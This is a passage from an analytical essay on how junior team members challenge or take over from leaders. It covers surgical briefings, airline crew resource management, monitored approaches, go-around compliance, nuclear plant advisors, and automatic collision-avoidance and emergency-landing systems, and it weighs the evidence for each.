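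This result is consistent with the open manner having a modest benefit or none. Trainees in both groups generally failed to challenge the consultant effectively. Sydor and colleagues' earlier experiment with steep and flat hierarchies had a similar outcome. A friendly stranger in a simulation may not undo what trainees have learned about consultants over several years, though an explicit order to keep quiet can evidently silence students within minutes.

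Leaders may also misjudge how approachable they are. Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, interviewed 12 obstetricians who had deliberately made mistakes in the simulations described earlier. They had been told to act as they might on a bad night, without bullying anyone. Many had thought being polite made them approachable, and were disturbed when their teams went along with the mistakes. One said "nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing".

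Pack and colleagues argue that existing training puts too much of the burden of speaking up on juniors. Drawing on their interviews, they suggest that leaders be present on the ward, think aloud so that others can hear their doubts, and discuss their own mistakes afterwards. One trainee had seen an obstetrician who was supposed to be on call in the hospital driving back into its car park, and would not have felt comfortable contacting him. The suggestions are sensible, but the researchers did not test whether leaders who adopt them hear more objections.

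A Swiss study, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing this in real operations. It evaluated a 30-to-90-second briefing in which the lead surgeon pauses the operation, explains the current situation, the next steps and possible problems, then invites questions and concerns. Staff rated how easily they could have raised an issue after each of 371 operations, 165 before the hospitals introduced the briefing and 206 afterwards. A score of 7 meant no hesitation.

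| Role | Before | After | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior surgeons | 6.07 | 6.06 | −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.34) |
| Scrub technicians | 5.91 | 6.28 | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.66) |
| Anaesthesia staff | 5.75 | 6.09 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) |
| Circulating staff | 5.81 | 6.09 | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.54) |

The three improvements are small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation each. The junior surgeons, who work directly under the lead surgeon, reported no change. They had already scored themselves above 6, so either they had little room to improve or they were unwilling to admit hesitation on a form. All the scores are self-reported, and the study did not count errors that people noticed but did not challenge.

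Earlier research linked the same briefing to fewer complications and lower mortality. Even if the briefing caused those improvements, they may not have come from people speaking up. Anaesthesia staff also felt better informed about the operation, and this change (0.73 points) was twice the change in how easily they could speak. Someone who knows the surgeon's plan can more easily notice when the operation departs from it.

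None of these trials compared training for juniors with training for leaders, so the case for starting with leaders rests on the large difference between the two surgeon scripts and on the arithmetic above. Starting with leaders also has a practical weakness, because the pilots who reject CRM outright probably include some of the captains who most need to change. If a course improves only willing captains, first officers still have to fly with the others.

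### Did CRM make flying safer?

Fatal accidents became much rarer during the decades when CRM spread, but we can't tell from the falling rate alone how much CRM contributed, if at all. Most of the fall came before the training became compulsory, and some of it came before United started the first full programme. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines installed systems that warn of high ground and other aircraft. CRM could have helped alongside these changes, and even become part of the new procedures.

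Evidence from the US Navy has a similar limitation. According to O'Connor and colleagues, a survey of 216 military accidents and other mishaps from the 1980s found that a lack of assertiveness was more often a cause when the aircraft's captain had a higher rank. The Navy introduced CRM late in that decade. In later surveys, most junior and senior naval aviators agreed that juniors were not afraid to speak up. This may reflect a real change, but the earlier finding comes from mishaps and the later one from questionnaires, so the two can't be compared directly.

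Helmreich and colleagues acknowledge that accidents are too rare to settle whether CRM works. Suppose that untrained crews have 0.5 fatal accidents per million flights and that training halves the rate. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 90 million flights by trained crews and another 90 million by untrained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group's flights would equal almost four years of the world's large-jet traffic at its 2012 level. The training is also now compulsory, so there are no untrained crews to compare.

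Airlines could measure intermediate outcomes instead, such as how often first officers challenge an unstable approach in a simulator. However, Pollitt and colleagues found few recent evaluations. They also describe critics' complaints that CRM has often become a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled presentations or e-learning that people complete alone. Regulators list the topics but largely let airlines decide the content. An average result for "CRM training" would therefore combine crews who practised taking control in a simulator with crews who only viewed slides.

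Captains were still flying in most of the accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020 that Becker and Ayton collected. If captains' larger share is partly due to first officers who don't intervene, training has not solved that problem. But it could have prevented many accidents, because the captains' share can stay the same while the total falls.

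## Can roles and procedures be arranged so that control changes hands in time?

A junior monitor who has been trained to intervene must still do something difficult at a very bad time. Organisations can also change roles and procedures so that a correction depends less on the monitor's courage.

### Letting the first officer fly

The simplest change is for the captain to monitor while the first officer flies. The captain then has more attention for decisions and can correct the first officer without challenging a superior. Werfelman points out that ship captains, control centre supervisors and military commanders often lead without operating the controls themselves.

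The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) argues for this arrangement after the crash of Korean Air flight 801. The Boeing 747 hit high ground on its approach to Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain, who was flying, descended too early through two minimum altitudes, and the first officer did not challenge him either time. The first officer called for a go-around about 6 seconds before impact, and the captain began one about 2 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground by about 450 feet if the captain had started the go-around 12 seconds before impact, when an automatic voice called "minimums".

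The board could not tell whether the first officer had missed the errors or noticed them but held back. It criticised a division of work in which one pilot flies, programs the autopilot and runs the whole procedure while the other only watches. The busy pilot may then take his colleague's silence as confirmation that all is well. At some airlines, the monitoring pilot reads out each step, such as the next altitude, before it is due, so the flying pilot would notice if the monitoring pilot went quiet.

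### How a monitored approach works

A monitored approach goes further by including a planned change of control near the ground. The first officer flies on instruments down to the decision height, where the crew must either see enough to land or go around. The captain monitors him and, near that height, starts looking for the runway. According to *Monitored Approach*, a description of the procedure, the first officer says "Decide" at decision height. If the captain answers "Land", he takes control and lands. If he answers "Go around", the first officer, who is still looking at his instruments, climbs away. In some versions, the first officer also climbs away if the captain has not taken control.

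| At decision height | Captain flying an ordinary approach | Monitored approach |
|---|---|---|
| Captain sees the runway | He lands | He says "Land", takes control and lands |
| Captain does not see it | He must break off, or the first officer must object | The first officer climbs away |
| Captain says and does nothing new | The descent continues until somebody intervenes | The first officer climbs away |

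A monitored approach makes the go-around the default, because the captain has to speak and act for the landing to happen. The first officer can refuse to land without challenging anyone, since he is following the procedure when he climbs away. In an ordinary approach, a silent or distracted crew keeps descending, and a first officer who wants to stop has to interrupt the captain.

The protection ends once the captain takes control. If he says "Land" when he shouldn't, the first officer is monitoring the captain again, as in the usual arrangement, with only a few seconds left. The procedure also does little about a landing that goes wrong after a good approach. In a 16-year sample, just over half of the landing excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) followed a fully stable approach, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the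 Flight Safety Foundation.

### Evidence for the monitored approach, and its costs

The accident data on who was flying favor having the captain monitor, but they do not show what would happen if airlines changed their procedures. A simulator experiment in the 1970s compared monitored and standard approaches directly. Four crews of airline instructors each flew 16 of each by hand in a DC-10 simulator. On most measures, the crews flew equally well with both methods. On approaches to a simple radio beacon, however, they strayed more from side to side near the end with the monitored method and sank further below the minimum altitude before climbing away. Many of the pilots disliked changing control so low, though less so after practice.

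With only four crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how accurately the crews flew, not how often a monitor caught a serious error, and catching such errors is the main reason for using the method.

Steve Last, a retired airline captain who campaigns for the procedure, makes a stronger claim in a leaflet also called *Monitored Approach*. He has collected more than 100 approach and landing events from 1990 to 2015 that involved crew error, and finds that each had at least one cause the procedure addresses. But the causes he counts include poor monitoring, poor preparation and overload, and it would be hard to find a crew error that involved none of them. A comparison of accident rates at similar airlines with and without the procedure would be far more persuasive.

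The main objection, which Becker and Ayton raise, is that captains who never fly may become worse at it. In a monitored approach the captain still lands, so the first officer misses the landing practice. If captains monitored from takeoff to touchdown, they would get no practice at flying, yet they would probably still take over in emergencies. Becker and Ayton found 17 announced changes of control in events with a technical failure or other emergency, and the captain took over from the first officer in 16 of them. The pilot with less recent practice would then be in control when flying is hardest. Similarly, the captain who took over on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had not practised stall recovery for years.

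The first officer may also be the weaker pilot. The NTSB thought a monitored approach might be unsuitable when the two pilots differ in handling skill and the autopilot is off. It asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to determine the extent to which airlines could safely use the method, and then to require that use.

Becker and Ayton note that the captain must fly at certain airports, such as Aspen and Funchal, and in some low-visibility conditions. These rules put the more experienced pilot at the controls, but they also leave the junior pilot to monitor the hardest approaches. A sensible compromise would be for captains to fly in easy conditions, monitor in difficult ones and practise difficult landings in a simulator. Werfelman reports that Beveridge and colleagues, in their 2018 review, asked for at least some guidance on when a captain should hand over control.

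Becker and Ayton suggest a more radical change, in which airlines train both pilots to command. The pilots would swap command as well as the flying with each flight, and the commander would always monitor. Both would stay in practice, and neither would permanently outrank the other. Airlines would have to provide a lot of training, and first officers would need somewhere to gain the experience to command. Nobody has tested whether differences in age and reputation would recreate the authority gradient.

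### Fixed limits and required replies

Airlines already have a rule meant to take judgement out of the decision to land. An approach is stable if the aircraft has the right path, speed, thrust, descent rate and landing configuration by a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Otherwise, the crew should go around.

Crews hardly ever go around after an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis put compliance with go-around policies at about 3%. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), which analysed US flight data and safety reports from 2015 to 2018, also found go-arounds after 3% of unstable approaches, and after only 16% of "egregious" ones. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still gives a range of 3% to 5%.

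In August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority warned that pilots were continuing more unstable approaches to landing. Its *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) reports that continuing makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely, usually a hard or long landing or a tail strike. The comparison is presumably with stable approaches. To judge the go-around rule, one would need to compare continued unstable approaches with go-arounds, which have their own risks.

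The size of the possible benefit is also uncertain. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented. But excursions were only about a third of all accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. Another analysis they cite puts the preventable share of approach and landing accidents above 80%, which would support the higher figure. Both estimates depend on experts judging afterwards what a go-around would have achieved.

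### Why crews continue

Fear of punishment seems to be a minor reason why pilots don't go around. The Flight Safety Foundation project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach or go-around. Pilots who had experienced both recalled one, chosen at random.

| Pilots who had experienced both | Recalling a go-around | Recalling a continued approach |
|---|---|---|
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
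| Company reprimands pilots for flying unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| General willingness to challenge the crew (out of 6) | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Thought afterwards that the decision was right (out of 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Pilots who continued to land and those who went around were equally willing to challenge a colleague in general, but they remembered the danger very differently. Those who continued were also more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them. Across the whole survey, 56% of those recalling a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those recalling a landing.

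A prompt may well help, but the survey cannot show how much. It randomised which event a pilot recalled, not whether anyone had spoken up during it. Worse approaches probably produced both more prompts and more go-arounds. A pilot who landed safely may also remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time.

The promise not to punish go-arounds that the Civil Aviation Authority wants is therefore worth making, but it is unlikely to change much where pilots already expect no punishment. Less than half of the pilots who continued an unstable approach expected a reprimand for continuing. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also suggest that an automatic alert for unstable approaches could be the most effective single measure. An alert gives both pilots the same information at the same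 moment, regardless of rank.

A couple of airlines told the project that they complied nearly 100% of the time, which suggests that the usual rate of 3% is not inevitable. However, the report does not name the airlines or explain how they did it. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found that compliance varied widely between airlines, but could not explain why. Studying what the most compliant airlines do differently would probably be more informative than issuing another general warning.

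Differing definitions of an unstable approach complicate the comparison. Most airlines require a go-around when an approach breaks one limit, but Blajev and Curtis report that the FAA's data programme calls an approach unstable only when it breaks more than two. An airline could improve its compliance rate by counting only its worst approaches.

### What full compliance would cost

If every unstable approach ended in a go-around, there would be eight to nine times as many go-arounds, by a rough estimate from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's figures. About 3% of approaches are unstable, and 3% of those end in a go-around, which is 0.09% of all approaches. Pilots start about 70% of go-arounds, and roughly a third of those are for unstable approaches, so unstable approaches account for about 23% of go-arounds. This means that about 0.39% of all approaches end in a go-around. If every unstable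 approach did, the figure would rise to about 3.3%.

Crews report a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, in one go-around in ten. Blajev and Curtis also reviewed 64 accidents and serious incidents involving go-arounds and judged the go-around itself high-risk in 18 of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that crews exceeded limits more often when they started a go-around somewhere other than the published missed approach point, where they usually practise.

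The estimate is probably too high in the long run, because crews who expected to go around would take more care to stabilize the approach in time, and those who went around more often would get better at going around. Still, if pilots consider a limit unrealistic, they will either go around needlessly or get used to ignoring the limit. Blajev and Curtis found that pilots considered the current criteria unrealistic, and proposed trying out new ones.

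Procedures must also set clear limits. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* describes a crew who continued with the flaps in the wrong position until the monitor noticed and corrected them. They landed without incident. The airline's procedures did not make clear when a crew who came out of cloud could continue to 500 feet, and the airline later issued a notice to clarify this.

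### Turning a warning into an instruction

A required reply can turn a warning into action. The Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to specify both the monitor's call and the flying pilot's response. In AIN's example, the monitor says "500 feet, unstable" and the flying pilot must answer "go-around". The monitor gives no opinion of the captain's flying, and an answer such as "it's correcting" is plainly wrong. On First Air flight 6560, the first officer only made a suggestion, which the captain could reject.

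Under the British guidance, the captain keeps final authority but should continue the approach only if he can name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous. Busy airspace is not normally enough. The captain now has to justify continuing, whereas usually the first officer has to justify going around. But if the captain refuses to go around without giving a reason, the first officer still has to decide whether to overrule him.

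Crews can also set limits for a particular landing. IFALPA's *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, describes a crew who expected a wind close to the permitted maximum. They agreed beforehand on a maximum groundspeed, and on a height below which the monitor would call a go-around if the displayed groundspeed exceeded that maximum. For example, if the approach speed is 140 knots and the tailwind limit is 10, the monitor should call when the groundspeed goes above 150, ignoring small corrections for air density. The monitor then doesn't have to judge whether the wind is too strong, and the captain has already agreed to the limit.

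Agreeing on a limit in advance could help in situations like Behrend and Dehais's tailwind experiment, where few monitoring first officers went around. Nobody has repeated the experiment with such a limit, though it would be fairly inexpensive to do.

### A written duty to object

American Airlines' old paragraph on the first officer's advice put him at fault if he said nothing. Besco points out that it also denied the captain the power to order the first officer to stop giving advice. Besco thought that without such support from the company's leaders, first officers would stop offering it.

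The earlier threshold model shows what such a duty might do if it also covered taking control. As before, *H* is the harm of a disaster, *C* the cost of a needless takeover and *S* the personal penalty for one. Now add a penalty *D* for failing to act when the rules require it, whether or not an accident follows. The monitor should take over when

p > (C + S − D) / (C + S + H)

With the earlier invented values of *H* = 100, *C* = 5 and *S* = 45, the threshold without a duty is 33%. A duty with a penalty of *D* = 45 lowers it to about 3%. But if the airline discovers only one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 4.5 and the threshold is still 30%. Flight data can reveal an unstable landing but not whether the first officer objected, so a rule about speaking is hard to enforce. It may be easier to lower *S* by protecting first officers who act than to detect breaches.

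The offshore helicopter case showed that pilots need practice in taking control even when a written rule requires them to do it. Becker and Ayton report that FAA guidance from 2022 calls for training all pilots, whatever their rank, to take control when they are monitoring and to respond properly when a colleague takes control. European rules require this practice only for captains who train others.

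They also point out an odd gap in standard procedures. When the autopilot is engaged, the pilot flying must keep his hands and feet close to the controls at critical moments in case it fails. When he flies by hand, the monitor has no similar duty. Having the monitor guard the controls could save a second or two near the ground, but it might also cause more dual inputs, so it needs testing first.

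### An adviser outside the chain of command

Nuclear plants tried adding an advisor who did not operate the controls. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to have a shift technical advisor available on every shift, with an engineering education and special training in diagnosing accidents.

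The advisor was to stand back from the work, form an independent view of what the plant was doing and advise the shift supervisor. This should make detection (*d*) more likely, because he is not busy with switches. It should also make a warning (*v*) more likely, because giving an opinion is his job. It does not make a takeover (*t*) more likely, because he cannot give orders and his influence depends on whether the supervisor respects him.

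That proved to be a weakness. Many early advisors had less operating experience than the people they advised, and crews did not always accept them. In 1985 the Commission allowed plants to give the job to a senior licensed operator who also had other duties on the shift. This gave the advisor more standing but less independence. When the Commission reviewed operating events in the early 1990s, it found cases where the person with both jobs was too busy with the plant to step back and advise.

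Those reviews covered individual events, so they do not show how many errors advisors catch or which version of the job works better. They do illustrate a tradeoff in choosing any independent checker: an outsider may lack an insider's credibility, but an insider gets drawn into the work and has less time to think.

### Letting the machine take over

A machine can take control when every person has failed to. US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if the pilot does nothing until almost the last possible moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly told him to recover, but he could not hear. The system pulled the aircraft out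 of the dive, and the student survived. The instructor had detected and voiced the error but could not take over, so the system supplied *t*, the only missing element.

Some small aircraft have an emergency landing system that a passenger can activate with a button, or that activates itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. The first such landing in a real emergency came near Denver in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The system activated by itself, and its automatic radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot. The two pilots on board were actually conscious and had put on oxygen masks, but they chose to let the system continue.

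Because real emergencies are rare, even a reliable system may act wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose that a crew is about to hit the ground on one flight in a million, and that the system saves 90% of those flights but activates wrongly on one flight in 100,000. A million flights would then have an average of 0.9 rescues and about 10 wrong activations. The system would do more good than harm only if fewer than 9% of the wrong activations caused a crash.

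When an automatic system activates wrongly, pilots have to override it. In October 2008, false data about the angle of the airflow led the flight computers on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after an automatic function, acting on data from a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

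To reduce this risk, the F-16 system's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system acts very late, when a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already, which reduces false activations. The pilot can also override it. An airliner full of passengers cannot recover nearly as sharply as a fighter, so its system would have to act earlier, when it is harder to tell a mistake from a normal approach near high ground.

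### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Some manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the crew rather than support it. In extended minimum crew operations, an airliner would still carry two pilots, but one could rest during cruise while the other flew alone. Long flights could then operate without the third or fourth pilot they now carry to cover rest periods.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea and concluded in 2025 that it could not establish that the idea would be as safe as two-pilot operations with current cockpit designs. The problems included fatigue, incapacitation, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and controls left unattended when the pilot on duty went to the toilet. EASA has since set aside plans for reduced crews and turned to "smart cockpit" technology that might first make two-pilot flights safer.

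While one pilot rests, nobody else is in the cockpit to detect, voice or correct the other's errors. A wrong altitude, a misread weather display or an unnoticed autopilot change would have to get past only one person and the machine. Nobody would notice if the pilot dozed off. The authority gradient would disappear during those hours, but only because the second pilot would be absent.

The resting pilot may also come back too late. On Air France flight 447, the captain returned 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, when the aircraft had already stalled. A pilot in deep sleep would need longer, and would then have to find out what had happened from a colleague who might be overloaded or unconscious.

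A second person can also stop a deliberate act. In March 2015 the first officer of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the cockpit door while the captain was out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain knew something was badly wrong and tried to break the door down, but he could not reach the controls.
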